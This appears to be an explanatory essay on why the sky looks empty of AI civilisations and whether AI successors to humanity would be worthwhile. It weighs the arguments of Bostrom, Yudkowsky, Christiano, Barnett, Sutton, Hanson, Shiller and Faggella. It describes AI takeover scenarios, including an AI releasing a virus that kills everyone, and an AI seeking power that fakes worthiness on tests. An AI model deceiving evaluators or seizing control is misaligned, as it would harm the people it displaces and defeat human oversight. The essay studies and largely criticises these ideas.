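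De Visscher suggests why we might not notice a galaxy full of AIs, but calls the explanation speculative. In this scenario, an AI's makers send it out to find planets and make them habitable. To protect itself from disasters such as gamma-ray bursts, which can do damage across many light years, the AI makes long, fast jumps to set up distant stores of its intelligence, and later fills in the space between them. It ignores us because we are neither a threat nor a resource. It spreads its activity thinly, and avoids stray signals because they waste energy.

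However, an AI can avoid waste and still use a lot of energy. An efficient computer does more with each watt, but it must still give off every watt it uses as heat, and it can always do more with more watts. Starlight escaping into empty space is about the largest waste of energy there is, so an AI that wanted to avoid waste would presumably begin by surrounding the stars. De Visscher's AI has to limit itself to a tiny share of the energy within its reach, which is odd for something that aims to keep increasing its own intelligence.

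### One exception is enough

Hanson's argument from competition challenges all these proposals. He notes that when imperial China closed itself to exploration, rival peoples in Europe and elsewhere eventually filled the gap. As with Garrett's war, a few exceptions among a great many civilisations would be enough to make the explanation fail. Expansion can also happen without anyone valuing it. Crabgrass spreads across lawns because the plants that spread most leave the most descendants. Rees and Livio may be right that natural selection won't shape the first AIs, but it would return as soon as there were many AIs that differed in how readily they copied themselves.

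The same goes for factions within a single civilisation. Hanson thinks that keeping them all at home for good would require a strong world government that controlled reproduction, local economic growth and even the spread of ideas.

Ivliev's quiet outposts are vulnerable too. If one in a billion ignored the limit on copying, its descendants could soon outnumber all the rest, and they would have no particular reason to stay quiet. He proposes local inspections and lets the founders shut down any outpost. But a shutdown order from the far side of the Galaxy would take about 100,000 years to arrive, and by then rogue probes moving at 1% of light speed could have travelled 1,000 light years, so the local inspectors would have to be very reliable.

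### Does a single AI escape the argument?

A single AI in complete control of its planet could be the strong government that Hanson describes. It could check its copies for errors, and it might keep the same goals for far longer than any human state has kept a law. It would also have no dissenters at home, so the argument about factions largely wouldn't apply to it. But it would have no authority over AIs on other planets.

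It would also have to stay at home for an extremely long time. Let $g$ be the chance that a stay-at-home AI begins to expand in any given million years. If there are $K$ such AIs with an average age of $A$ million years, and they make their choices independently, the chance that none has yet begun is

$$e^{-gKA}.$$

Crawford's average head start of 2.5 billion years makes $A$ about 2,500. For an even chance that a single AI has stayed at home throughout, $g$ must be about one in 3,600. For an even chance that all of a thousand AIs have done so, $g$ must be about one in 3.6 million. A typical AI would then stay at home for 3.6 trillion years, more than 250 times the present age of the universe. Staying at home is also easier to reverse than leaving, because an AI can always leave later but may find its probes hard to recall.

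The best reply is that the choices may not be independent. If some fact of physics made distant stars useless for practically any goal, all AIs would stay at home for the same reason, and $g$ could be close to zero everywhere. This gives Smart's hypothesis and aestivation an advantage over Popov's, because physics is the same on every planet and motives probably aren't. But such a fact would have to make distant matter worth less than the very few resources needed to fetch it. It isn't enough to show that matter closer to home is more useful, or that the same matter will be more useful later.

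De Visscher has another way to rule out exceptions. When two AIs meet, he argues, each tries to absorb the other's intelligence, and the two merge. A single rogue species can ruin the zoo hypothesis, but a network of merged AIs would have no rogue left to reveal the others. However, AIs can merge only after they have met, so at least one must already have travelled, and nothing prevents it from being conspicuous before the merger. An AI would also have good reason to refuse a merger that might change its goals. And in a mind the size of the Galaxy, a message and its reply could take up to 200,000 years, which would give distant parts plenty of time to drift into disagreement.

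One AI could perhaps impose silence on everyone else. Hanson imagines that the first civilisation to expand valued the universe's natural appearance very highly and forced all latecomers to preserve it. He had to assume faster-than-light travel for this to cover the whole sky. Without it, a conservationist AI might police its own galaxy, but that wouldn't explain why all the other galaxies look natural too.

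### What searches could find

An AI that used most of a galaxy's starlight would turn it into waste heat that an infrared telescope could detect. Ivliev reports that a survey published in 2015 searched data from the WISE space telescope for such galaxies and found no obvious cases. But an AI that surrounded only its own star would change the output of a galaxy of 100 billion stars by about one part in 100 billion, which is too little for any survey of whole galaxies to detect.

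Ivliev recommends looking for quiet expansion closer to Earth. Old probes could survive for a very long time on the Moon, on asteroids or in stable orbits, and researchers have proposed checking spacecraft's existing detailed images of the lunar surface. He also suggests checking nearby planets for lights on the night side, strange patterns of orbiting dust, and gases that ordinary chemistry and biology can't explain.

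The different explanations of the silence lead us to expect different things from these searches.

| | Waste heat from whole galaxies | Probes in the Solar System | Signs of technology at single stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI has arisen nearby | No | No | No |
| AIs stay at home | No | No | Perhaps, at their home stars |
| AIs spread quietly | No | Probably | Perhaps, but faint and at many stars |

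Finding no probes would be evidence against quiet expansion, and a more thorough search would make that evidence stronger. If a survey had a 50% chance of finding a probe that was there, finding nothing would halve the odds that one is there. Finding no probes would not help distinguish the first row from the second. To do that, astronomers would have to examine a great many individual stars, and they could still miss an AI that used a small part of its star's light.

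A positive result would be more informative. A dead probe on the Moon would show that someone had mastered interstellar travel and then failed, or declined, to fill the Galaxy. By Hanson's reasoning, that would be bad news for anyone who hopes our descendants will fill it. A single star glowing with waste heat among untouched neighbours would be better evidence for the stay-at-home AI, especially if the heat had lasted so long that whatever produced it could easily have spread. Even then, the heat alone wouldn't show whether the computers had outlived their makers or were still working for them.

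## A successor without consciousness or worthwhile aims

A successor that spreads visibly has passed the Great Filter, whatever it feels or wants. Waste heat from a distant star might persuade astronomers that something there was computing, but it would not help them decide whether anything there was happy or whether the computing had any point. People who hear that an AI takeover would be "only a replacement" may take unwarranted comfort from the phrase, assuming that whatever mattered about the makers would pass to the successor.

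### Three things that might persist

A successor needs problem-solving ability to take over one planet and settle others. It might also be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that successor, whereas there is presumably nothing it is like to be a calculator. And it might have worthwhile lives or projects. But problem-solving ability doesn't guarantee consciousness, and a successor with both could still spend its existence on something pointless or miserable.

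The example of an AI that makes paperclips comes from *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). A well-meaning team makes a mistake in an AI's goals, and the AI starts turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities". Greater intelligence would not correct the mistake, because an agent that judges every option by its present goal will keep that goal if giving it up would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom leaves open whether such an AI would have any inner life.

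Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes a society without conscious experience. Its technology is far ahead of ours, and some of its machinery is much cleverer than any person, but it contains nobody whose welfare matters. Bostrom writes, "In a sense, this would be an uninhabited society." He objects to the lack of experience, not to machines replacing humans, since he thinks it makes no basic moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon.

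He also describes workers who are conscious but do only drab, repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic statistic. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), Matthew Barnett imagines a happier civilisation of AIs that make paperclips and get conscious satisfaction from it.

| Successor | Solves problems? | Feels anything? | Lives or projects worth having? |
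|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip AI that feels nothing | Yes | No | No |
| Uninhabited society | Yes | No | No |
| Conscious workers doing endless drudgery | Yes | Yes | Few, if any |
| Conscious AIs that enjoy making paperclips | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Varied civilisation of happy machines | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If all five spread at the same speed and built the same solar collectors, they would look much the same from a distance. "Only a replacement" is a fair answer to whether the takeover explains the empty sky. But it badly misdescribes what the makers' planet has lost in the first two cases, where as little of value survives as on the war planet.

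The outcome could be worse than an extinction that leaves no successor. The war planet leaves its neighbourhood free for others, whereas a paperclip AI might take galaxies that happier civilisations would otherwise have settled. It might also build workers that can suffer, if pain were an efficient way to control them. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) repeats the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's warning that conscious AIs, copied in great numbers and run at high speed, could suffer on an unprecedented scale.

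### How a society could lose its inhabitants

Bostrom's uninhabited society could come about through economic competition, without any AI attacking anyone. In his scenario, people copy their minds into computers, and the copies compete for work. Engineers learn to separate a mind into modules, so a copy that rents an arithmetic module can do its accounts more cheaply than one that maintains its own. Modules built to a common standard can work with more partners, which puts pressure on everyone to standardise. Copies then hand over language to modules, and eventually the decisions about their personal lives. Some would rather do these tasks themselves, as some people grow their own vegetables, but more efficient competitors gradually push them aside.

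Eventually there might be no whole minds left, only modules and vast networks of modules. Bostrom compares these networks to corporations. People dissolve a corporation without guilt because they don't think it feels anything beyond what its staff feel, and the networks would have no staff to feel anything.

One hope is that consciousness and play would survive as displays. Peacocks grow extravagant tails, and people write poetry and throw parties, partly because such things are hard to fake. Bostrom doubts that this would preserve much of value. Minds that reproduce by copying wouldn't need to court mates, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly instead of relying on its displays. Many hard-to-fake displays also have little value in themselves.

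The argument requires that competition continue unchecked and that the most efficient arrangement lack consciousness. The second requirement has much less support. Bostrom grants that modules for mathematics, language and decision-making might have to be tailored to one another, in which case something like a whole human mind could remain the best design. He claims only that we have no good reason to count on this.

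Hanson expects visible expansion because competition would favour successors that spread. Bostrom worries that the same competition would also favour successors that did each job most efficiently, whether or not they were conscious. His remedy is a single authority strong enough to control how minds evolve, but such an authority might also be strong enough to prevent the expansion Hanson expects.

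### Is value fragile?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the danger of AI takeover, argues in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a worthwhile future will not happen by accident. He isn't attached to human bodies or customs. He would be delighted by a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures he couldn't begin to understand. But he thinks that such a galaxy will exist only if something that wants it is in charge. His argument runs roughly as follows:

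1. A good future depends on several values at once, and the loss of just one can leave almost nothing worth having.
2. Most possible minds do not share these values, which came from the particular history of human evolution.
3. A powerful AI would arrange the universe to suit its own goals.
4. So unless the AI reliably inherits the values that matter, the future will be nearly worthless.

He supports the first step with imaginary minds that are almost right. One has every human value except a dislike of boredom, so it replays a single perfect experience until the end of time. Another wants the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, and doesn't care whether it has really done either. A third makes real discoveries but places no value on experience, so nobody enjoys them. (Yudkowsky admits he isn't sure this last mind is possible.)

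Yudkowsky argues that a successful mind need not get bored. It has to try new things in order to learn, but an efficient agent explores only as long as exploring helps it achieve its goals. Once it has found the best option available, it can repeat that option forever. In his view, wanting novelty for its own sake is a human peculiarity.

Much turns on how the different values combine. Suppose there are ten, and an AI has an independent 90% chance of inheriting each. If losing any one ruins everything, the chance of a good future is

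$$0.9^{10}\approx 35\%.$$

If each value instead contributes a tenth of the total, the AI preserves 90% of it on average. Yudkowsky says that some losses would be fatal and others wouldn't, but all his examples are fatal losses, so we can learn little from them about how often a plausible mistake would be fatal. The argument may also prove too much. People's values differ too, so if small differences are ruinous once somebody has enough power, we should be nearly as afraid of giving the future to a human stranger.

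Yudkowsky has since restated the case in a book with Nate Soares. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* summarises one of the book's arguments, that an AI might follow instructions at first but later pursue any of a huge number of outcomes, nearly all incompatible with human survival. The essay replies that this isn't completely false but doesn't justify so much confidence. Developers might, for example, first build an AI reliable enough to take over human researchers' work and solve the remaining problems.

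The argument is weakest where it infers what goals an AI will probably have from what most possible goals are like. Training doesn't select goals at random, just as writers don't choose letters at random, which is why most books make sense even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish. To know how bad the result would be, we need to know how training selects goals, and we can't learn that by counting the possible ones.

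### When would an unaligned AI be a good successor?

An *unaligned* AI is one that isn't trying to do what its makers want. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asks whether there are any such AIs we should be happy to see inherit the universe. He calls an AI a good successor if he would rather give it control than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of an aligned AI. If extinction is worth nothing, this demanding standard requires the successor's future to be worth at least 90% of the future an aligned AI would achieve.

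Christiano disagrees with the idea that we should cheer on our artificial descendants whatever they choose to do. In a passage Barnett quotes, he says that people picture AIs as children who will spread through the universe making their own strange art. He thinks it would be just as realistic to picture an automated PepsiCo maximising its profits.

He also distinguishes between whether an AI deserves kindness and whether its goals deserve to succeed. A conscious AI might deserve not to be mistreated and still want to fill the galaxy with something worthless. He thinks the goals matter far more for the distant future, because they determine what gets made next. An AI that felt nothing but wanted a flourishing universe could create trillions of happy beings, while one that had a rich inner life but wanted to make paperclips might create none, and could even replace itself with something more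 efficient that felt nothing. The table's column about feeling should therefore be read as describing the whole future that a successor brings about, not just the successor itself.

Christiano nevertheless thinks that some unaligned AIs would be good successors. He starts from the golden rule. Many of us would feel uneasy about ruining the people of Alpha Centauri for our own benefit, even if they could do nothing for us in return for being spared. He then imagines that we simulate a planet, let intelligent life evolve on it, and hand our world over to the resulting civilisation. These aliens would not be aligned with us, but if they came from the same range of possible civilisations as we did, it is hard to say why it would be so much better for us to have the universe than for them to have it.

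The comparison with aliens is much less convincing for the kinds of AI that companies build. Christiano himself calls the simulation plan implausible and hopelessly impractical, and he is unsure how far a process could depart from natural evolution and still produce good successors. If forced to guess, he would say that good but unaligned successors could recover about 25% of the value we lose by failing to align AI, but he says more thought might move that figure to zero or above 90%. He would still rather build an aligned AI than a probably good successor, since people could then reflect first and hand over control later if they still wanted to.

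### What an AI might inherit from human culture

The most likely successor might not be very alien. Barnett points out that developers train AIs largely on human writing, which is full of ideas about what is worth having. He expects these ideas to shape the AIs' goals, even if those goals don't exactly match people's. If so, an AI's chances of acquiring each of the ten values in the earlier calculation would not be independent. An AI that learned about friendship and curiosity from the same books, for example, would probably acquire both or neither.

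He also thinks consciousness is probably not rare. Octopuses and humans both seem to have it, yet their last common ancestor was a simple worm that lived more than 530 million years ago, so consciousness may have evolved more than once. Similar pressures might produce it in machines that have to cope with a complicated physical world.

Barnett then questions how good a future with aligned AI would be. He argues that few people want above all to fill the universe with happy beings. Most people with an obedient AI would use it to make themselves and their families richer. Whether the machines serving them felt anything would depend mainly on which kind was cheaper, as it would in an economy run by unaligned AIs. He concludes that someone who cares only about total happiness has no clear reason to prefer aligned AI, and that the usual case for making AI safety an overwhelming priority rests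 on confusing existential risk with replacement by another form of life. He still thinks the deaths of everyone alive at the time would be terrible.

A commenter objected that Barnett had looked for value in the ordinary economy, when most of it could come from a minority who deliberately try to create good lives. If 1% of a civilisation's resources go to such people, and they produce a thousand times as much value per unit as the ordinary economy does by accident, they account for about 91% of the total value. The comparison between successors would then depend on which is more likely to contain such a minority, and the commenter thought that humans who reflected on their values were fairly likely to. Barnett replied that unaligned AIs might also care about creating good lives, perhaps more than humans do.

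However, an AI can learn what people care about without caring about it, much as a good con artist understands trust. Barnett accepts that this could happen, and it is the biggest weakness in his argument. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), gives a reason to expect the problem to get worse. He thinks that training an AI to predict human text is safer than reinforcement learning, in which developers reward it for results. He accepts that the apparent niceness of current chatbots is some evidence in their favour, but says that many of the reasons for feeling good about them have been growing weaker, and he expects future AIs to be different. An AI trained mostly by reinforcement learning may keep only the parts of human culture that helped it get results.

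### Could AI systems be conscious?

Much recent research follows a method that Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and others set out in 2023. They took several scientific theories of consciousness, listed the features each theory associates with it, and checked AI systems for those features. NDTV's *Can AI Become Conscious?* (2026) reports their conclusion that no system of the time seemed to be conscious, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with the listed features. A follow-up paper, published online in November 2025, defended the method while acknowledging how unsettled the science is.

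The method depends on *computational functionalism*, the view that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness, whatever carries it out. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) notes that different theories can also lead to opposite conclusions about the same system. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, tried to allow for this by combining a range of theories. They found that the evidence is against 2024 language models being conscious, but not decisively, and is much weaker than the evidence against simpler AI systems being conscious.

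Chandaria and colleagues group theories of consciousness by whether they take it to depend on behaviour, computation, the physical pattern of cause and effect inside a system, the organisation of a living body, or a body's interactions with its surroundings. Their estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious range from below 1% to about 80%, depending on how much one trusts each kind of theory and how one interprets the evidence. They warn that these figures illustrate the effect of different assumptions and are not measurements.

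Experts and companies disagree about whether AI is conscious. In a 2020 survey cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), about 82% of professional philosophers rejected or leaned against the view that the AI of the day was conscious, though AI has changed a great deal since. According to the L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026), Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, says there is no evidence that AI is conscious now, while Anthropic treats the question as open for its own model, Claude. In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming doubts both the claim that "of course AI is not conscious" and the claim that "your AI is probably already conscious".

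None of this research studied an AI capable of replacing its makers. Chandaria and colleagues give one reason to think such an AI would be a stronger candidate for consciousness than today's chatbots. Many of the features that the theories associate with consciousness are also useful for general intelligence, so more capable systems may have more of them. This argument wouldn't persuade anyone who thinks consciousness requires a living body.

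Developers might also choose to keep consciousness out. Suleyman says that if it began to emerge in training, he would call for all AI development to stop until developers could design it out. This would be sensible, since it would avoid creating machines that suffer. But if a machine designed this way took over, it would be no more conscious than Bostrom's uninhabited society, and anything of value in the future would have to come from what it created.

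### Does the silence show that machines stay unconscious?

Dougan attributes the absence of visible alien civilisations to declining populations. He also treats it as evidence about machine consciousness, and suggests restating the Fermi paradox as "Machines will not become conscious, otherwise we would see them colonising the universe".

This inference works only if conscious machines are much more likely to spread than unconscious ones. Dougan offers little support for that beyond his claim that tools will stop once their makers are gone. But a self-sufficient machine wouldn't need to be conscious to keep running. An unconscious paperclip AI would have as much use for other stars as a conscious one, and its solar collectors would be just as easy to see.

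In the earlier worked example, the forecaster thinks it equally likely that 1,000 past civilisations or only 0.01 reached our level within view. Suppose the forecaster also initially gives a 50% probability to advanced machines becoming conscious, and thinks a civilisation with conscious machines has a one in ten chance of expanding visibly. How an empty sky changes the forecaster's probabilities then depends on what unconscious machines would do.

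| Chance of visible expansion with unconscious machines | Probability that machines become conscious, after looking at the sky |
|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.001 | 42% |
| 0.05 | Just under 50% |
| 0.1 | 50% |

If unconscious machines spread at least half as readily as conscious ones, the silence is almost no evidence about consciousness. Even in the first row, which uses all of Dougan's assumptions about unconscious machines, the probability falls only to a third, because a lack of civilisations could also explain the empty sky. To reach his conclusion, he would also have to show that civilisations were common and that conscious machines rarely choose not to spread.

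His own theory weakens the inference further. If populations everywhere dwindled to nothing before anyone had built machines that could maintain themselves, we would see no signs of other civilizations, whether or not machines could ever become conscious.

If spacefaring civilisations contained enormous numbers of observers, we would expect to find ourselves in one. A commenter under *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* suggested that we don't because such civilisations may contain no observers. The commenter mentioned the Scramblers, intelligent but unconscious aliens in Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight*, and said that evolving into something like them "sure sounds like extinction to me". It might well be the extinction of everyone who could experience anything, but it would not be a filter, since Scramblers that spread among the stars would still be visible.

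The commenter's question is at least a better basis than Dougan's for arguing that machines stay unconscious, because it doesn't depend on unconscious machines not spreading. If conscious machines will eventually outnumber biological people by a trillion to one, it seems odd that we are biological. But this is a version of the doomsday argument, and the self-indication assumption cancels it in the same way. If our successors never spread at all, that would also explain our being biological just as well.

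## A succession that people choose

Some people who expect AI to replace humanity don't want to prevent it. In October 2026, Elon Musk wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has no further function. According to *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026), many readers took him to mean that machines should replace our species. He might only have meant that they will, or that it wouldn't matter much if they did.

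People who welcome AI successors often run three claims together:

- Succession will happen.
- It would be no loss to the universe.
- We may bring it about.

None of these claims follows from the others. You can predict a war without welcoming it, and a family that would be happier in your house than you are still has no right to throw you out. Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly moves between the claims. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes his prediction that superintelligent AI is "just the next step in evolution" and reports that he has also made a moral accusation, calling efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist".

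### Is succession inevitable?

The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and a winner of the Turing Award, has made the best-known case for the prediction. He set it out in September 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
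3. They won't stop at the human level, so superintelligence will follow.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around gain resources and power.
5. So power will pass to AIs, or to humans whom AI has augmented.

Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) covered a speech that month in which Sutton presented the same four premises. His conclusion is weaker than it sounds because it counts augmented humans as successors, and they could come to run the world without anybody being lost. Successors could also gain power without taking all of it. And people who disagree about how to run the world can still agree on particular limits, as rival governments did when they signed nuclear treaties. Nielsen's *Which Future?* (2026) adds that humanity will never invent most possible technologies, so it matters which ideas and institutions guide the search. Sutton's prediction may come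 true, but he goes too far in calling it inevitable.

Sutton also thinks we should welcome succession. In his account, the universe produced stars, then planets, then life, and now life is producing things by design. Plants and animals copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas a designer can understand a mind and change it. He says we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers, and he thinks we should be proud of them. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change than someone who likes it. Patel replied that a Russian in the 1900s might have had good reason to want change but should still have asked what kind of change was coming.

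Sutton opposes central control based on fear and favours "decentralized cooperation", which BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against "centralized control" of AI regulation based on fear* describes as people or machines pursuing different goals to their mutual benefit. This is attractive while each side has something to offer, but machines would gain little from our cooperation at the stage Cotra calls supremacy, when work goes faster without humans.

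In 2023 Sutton said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession", as Jacobin reported. Speaking to Patel, he said that any change should be voluntary. These positions are in tension, because if succession is inevitable, nobody can refuse it, and people can choose at most how it happens. Predicting succession also doesn't entitle anyone to hasten it, just as knowing that everyone alive today will die doesn't entitle anyone to hasten their deaths.

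### Machines as children

The idea that AI successors would be no loss owes much to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who called them our "mind children" in a 1988 book of that name. His argument has five steps:

1. Humans pass on much of what makes them human through culture, not genes.
2. Machines will be able to absorb that culture and develop it without human help.
3. Biology will stop humans from keeping up with them.
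4. Your descendants are whoever inherits what matters about you, so these machines will be our descendants.
5. Parents lose little when their children outgrow and outlive them.

Moravec expected people to live off the machines' work for a while and then fade away. He thought little would have to be lost, since the machines could remember almost everything about us. He also imagined a robot surgeon transferring a person's mind into a machine piece by piece, in which case some of our successors would be the original people, now in machine form.

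That possibility divides people who otherwise sound alike. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, argues that many people in Silicon Valley want posthumans to replace our biological species but reject replacement by separate AIs. They want to merge with machines or upload their own minds. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel distinguishes the two less sharply in *Humble Superintelligence* (2026). He accepts a significant chance that superintelligence will cause our extinction, but thinks the AI might itself be humanity, or at least carry on much of what is worth preserving in it.

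Hanson took up Moravec's phrase in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he argued that we must free our artificial descendants to choose what they become. He insists in *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* that he means "descendants" literally. He argues that in the general theory of Darwinian selection, a descendant is a later thing that resembles you because you helped to cause it, and DNA is only one way to pass on a resemblance. Even the pebbles you kick, and the pebbles they hit, are descendants of a sort, though they share little with you and friction soon ends the line. A computer virus that can alter its own copies might last longer, and an advanced AI that had absorbed our whole culture could continue indefinitely.

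Hanson says evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants and be wary of rivals who live alongside them. Since future AIs don't exist yet, he counts them as descendants. One commenter replied that Hanson had given no argument for caring about descendants of this kind. People care about their children because of instinct and tradition, and extending the word "descendants" to machines won't make people care about them in the same way.

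Timing also matters. Children usually take over as their parents grow old, whereas a superintelligence built in the next few decades would be a rival as well as a descendant, because it would share the planet with billions of people who expected to go on living there. Hanson also thinks the descendants most worth indulging are, among other things, those that least hurt our other descendants, and an AI that killed everyone's children would rank very low by that standard.

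### Would human heirs share our values?

Hanson points out that our biological descendants won't share our values either, which is harder to answer. Human values have changed a lot and will presumably keep changing, so people in the distant future may want things that would appal us. Few of us think this entitles us to control them. If AIs are our descendants too, their strange values may give us no better reason to stop them.

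In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz recounts an exchange on this between Hanson and Grace. Grace suggested that a core of human values, such as experiencing happiness, has changed little, perhaps because we are a particular kind of animal, whereas an AI could value anything. Hanson answered that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do, and that anthropology shows how varied human values can be.

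Hanson is right that we should compare an AI with a humanity whose values keep changing, not one that keeps our present values forever. Suppose each generation keeps 99% of what its parents cared about. After 120 generations, or about 3,000 years, only about 30% would remain. An AI that began with 30% and never changed would be a worse heir than our descendants for those 3,000 years, but a better one after that.

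However, an AI might start with none of our values, or change much faster than we do. The calculation also treats every change as a loss, but many people would count the abolition of slavery as an improvement that their ancestors could have been persuaded to accept. We can accept that our heirs will differ from us without accepting whatever they turn out to want. Patel pointed out to Sutton that the Nazis were human. We would still worry about handing power to the next generation if we expected them to be Nazis.

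### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, goes further than saying that replacement would be acceptable. Shiller, who later worked on the Digital Consciousness Model, argues that we should engineer our own extinction:

1. We will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including their capacity for love, happiness and art.
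2. We could fairly easily leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy. Evolution shaped us for survival, not for well-being.
3. If we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial creatures could get more well-being out of them than humans do.
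5. So once we can make such creatures, we should let humanity die out and leave the resources to them.

The principle about future generations needs defending because following it may benefit nobody in particular. A policy that protects the climate also changes who meets whom and which children they have. The people who enjoy the better climate would not otherwise have existed, so we can't say the policy improved their lives. Yet most of us think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small gain, even if the victims owed their existence to our decision. Shiller argues that if we have reason not to choose a worse future, we have a similar reason to choose a better one. Because the choice determines who will exist, harming future people is hard to distinguish from failing to help them.

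Shiller rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be much smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. He claims that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing" for us to do as a species, but not that anyone has a duty to take part or should lose the right to have children.

He also answers three objections. The first is that imperfection makes life richer, and he replies that we could give artificial creatures exactly as much of it as is good for them. The second is that medicine could perfect humans instead, and he replies that human bodies are hard to fix and would still need food and space. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity, and he replies that designed creatures could be more varied than we are, and that we could keep a small number of humans as well.

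The premise about limited resources is weaker if machines can leave Earth. It may hold on a crowded planet, where people and machines would compete for land, but Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. A successor that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave us all the sunlight we now receive while giving up almost none of its own energy. If it went on to other stars, it could add an enormous amount of well-being to the universe without replacing anyone. Shiller's argument therefore gives us a reason to make happy machines, but not to die out unless those machines would stay on Earth.

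We may also lose more than he allows, because many people would find their lives emptier if they thought humanity would end soon after them. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that artificial beings could help by providing a "collective afterlife", human-like lives that continue after we die. But human descendants would provide one too, so this is a reason to have artificial offspring as well as human children, not instead of them.

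### Conditions for a worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about what should come after humanity, doesn't think that just any AI would do. By a *worthy successor* he means an AI so capable and so valuable in itself that we would want it, and not humanity, to determine the future. His case has roughly four steps:

1. What matters most is that life keeps gaining new powers and experiences, whichever species carries it on.
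2. Humans are unlikely to be the best possible way of doing this.
3. An AI could take it much further if it were conscious and able to keep developing new powers.
4. So we should aim to build such an AI and let it take over, and avoid handing the future to any other kind.

In *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, Shapiro (2026), who used to believe that humans were a stepping stone to machines, explains Faggella's term "potentia" as something like the spark of life. In an interview with the writer Robert Wright (2026), Faggella discussed which kinds of succession to avoid and which traits to look for. By his standard, a paperclip AI that felt nothing would be a disaster, and so would Bostrom's uninhabited society.

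We would have to recognise a worthy successor before handing over control, and an AI seeking power would have every reason to appear worthy. Suppose that one candidate in ten is worthy, and that 95% of the worthy candidates and 5% of the others pass a test. A candidate that passes has a 68% chance of being worthy. If half of the unworthy candidates can fake a pass, that chance falls to 17%. Repeating the test won't help much if the same deception works every time.

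People would also have to agree on what counts as worthy. Patel suggested the modest aim of raising AIs as we raise children, to be honest and refuse to do harm, without planning their lives for them. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values we can all agree on. If there aren't, whoever builds the successor will probably decide for everyone else what "worthy" means.

Even a sound test would cover only the first successor. Nielsen points out that if superintelligences wiped out humanity, they would face the same problem with whatever came after them. If each had a 99% chance of choosing a worthy heir, the chance that every heir had been worthy would fall to half after 69 handovers. With a new generation of AI every year, 69 handovers would take less than a human lifetime.

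### Is it prejudice to prefer humans?

Advocates of succession often answer their critics with a charge of prejudice. Shiller compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of one's own sex or race. Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, puts some of the fear of AI down to prejudice against "the very idea of a metal mind" and some to a fear of change. Sutton has cautioned against confining AIs to an inferior status, according to Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*

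Hanson developed the charge in September 2026, in *Beware Othering AIs*. He argues that people tend to see outsiders as clever barbarians who would kill them given the chance, and use this as an excuse to kill or enslave the outsiders first. Defenders of slavery in the United States said that freed slaves would kill everyone else, and they were wrong. Hanson thinks that humans are unusually good to one another because of their culture, which we are now giving to AIs. He expects AIs to need discipline while young, as children do, and eventually to be free.

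The comparison is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a conscious AI's suffering wouldn't matter, but it is much weaker evidence that AIs are safe. Enslaved people were human, and everyone had long experience of how humans behave, which nobody has with superintelligence. As one commenter observed, children can't become unimaginably smarter than their parents. Enslaved people also existed already and had a right to their freedom, whereas we can still decide not to build the AIs that would replace us.

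That difference also weakens Shiller's charge. Racial prejudice has victims, but if people go on having children and never build a replacement, no artificial person has lost anything, because none has ever existed. Shiller could reply that we would still have passed up a better future, and perhaps we would have, but that is a different fault from prejudice.

Preferring humans to AIs that already exist is harder to defend. Most people think parents may do more for their own children than for strangers, and people might owe humanity a similar loyalty. Racists can make the same argument about their own race, but loyalty to your children entitles you to spend your money on them, not to mistreat other people's children. Someone who refuses to give up her home or her vote to a happier being can still accept that its happiness matters as much as her own.

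In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) is more worried about people who feel too little loyalty to humanity. He warns that utilitarians at AI companies want to maximise total well-being, imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs, and might risk human extinction to achieve it.

### The same successor by two routes

Imagine that a varied civilisation of happy machines replaces humanity in one of two ways. In the violent version, an AI releases a virus that kills eight billion people within weeks and then happens to build this civilisation. In the voluntary version, people make the machines on purpose and live among them, and each couple has only one child. Each generation is then half the size of the last, so if generations are 30 years apart, the last human dies of old age about a thousand years from now.

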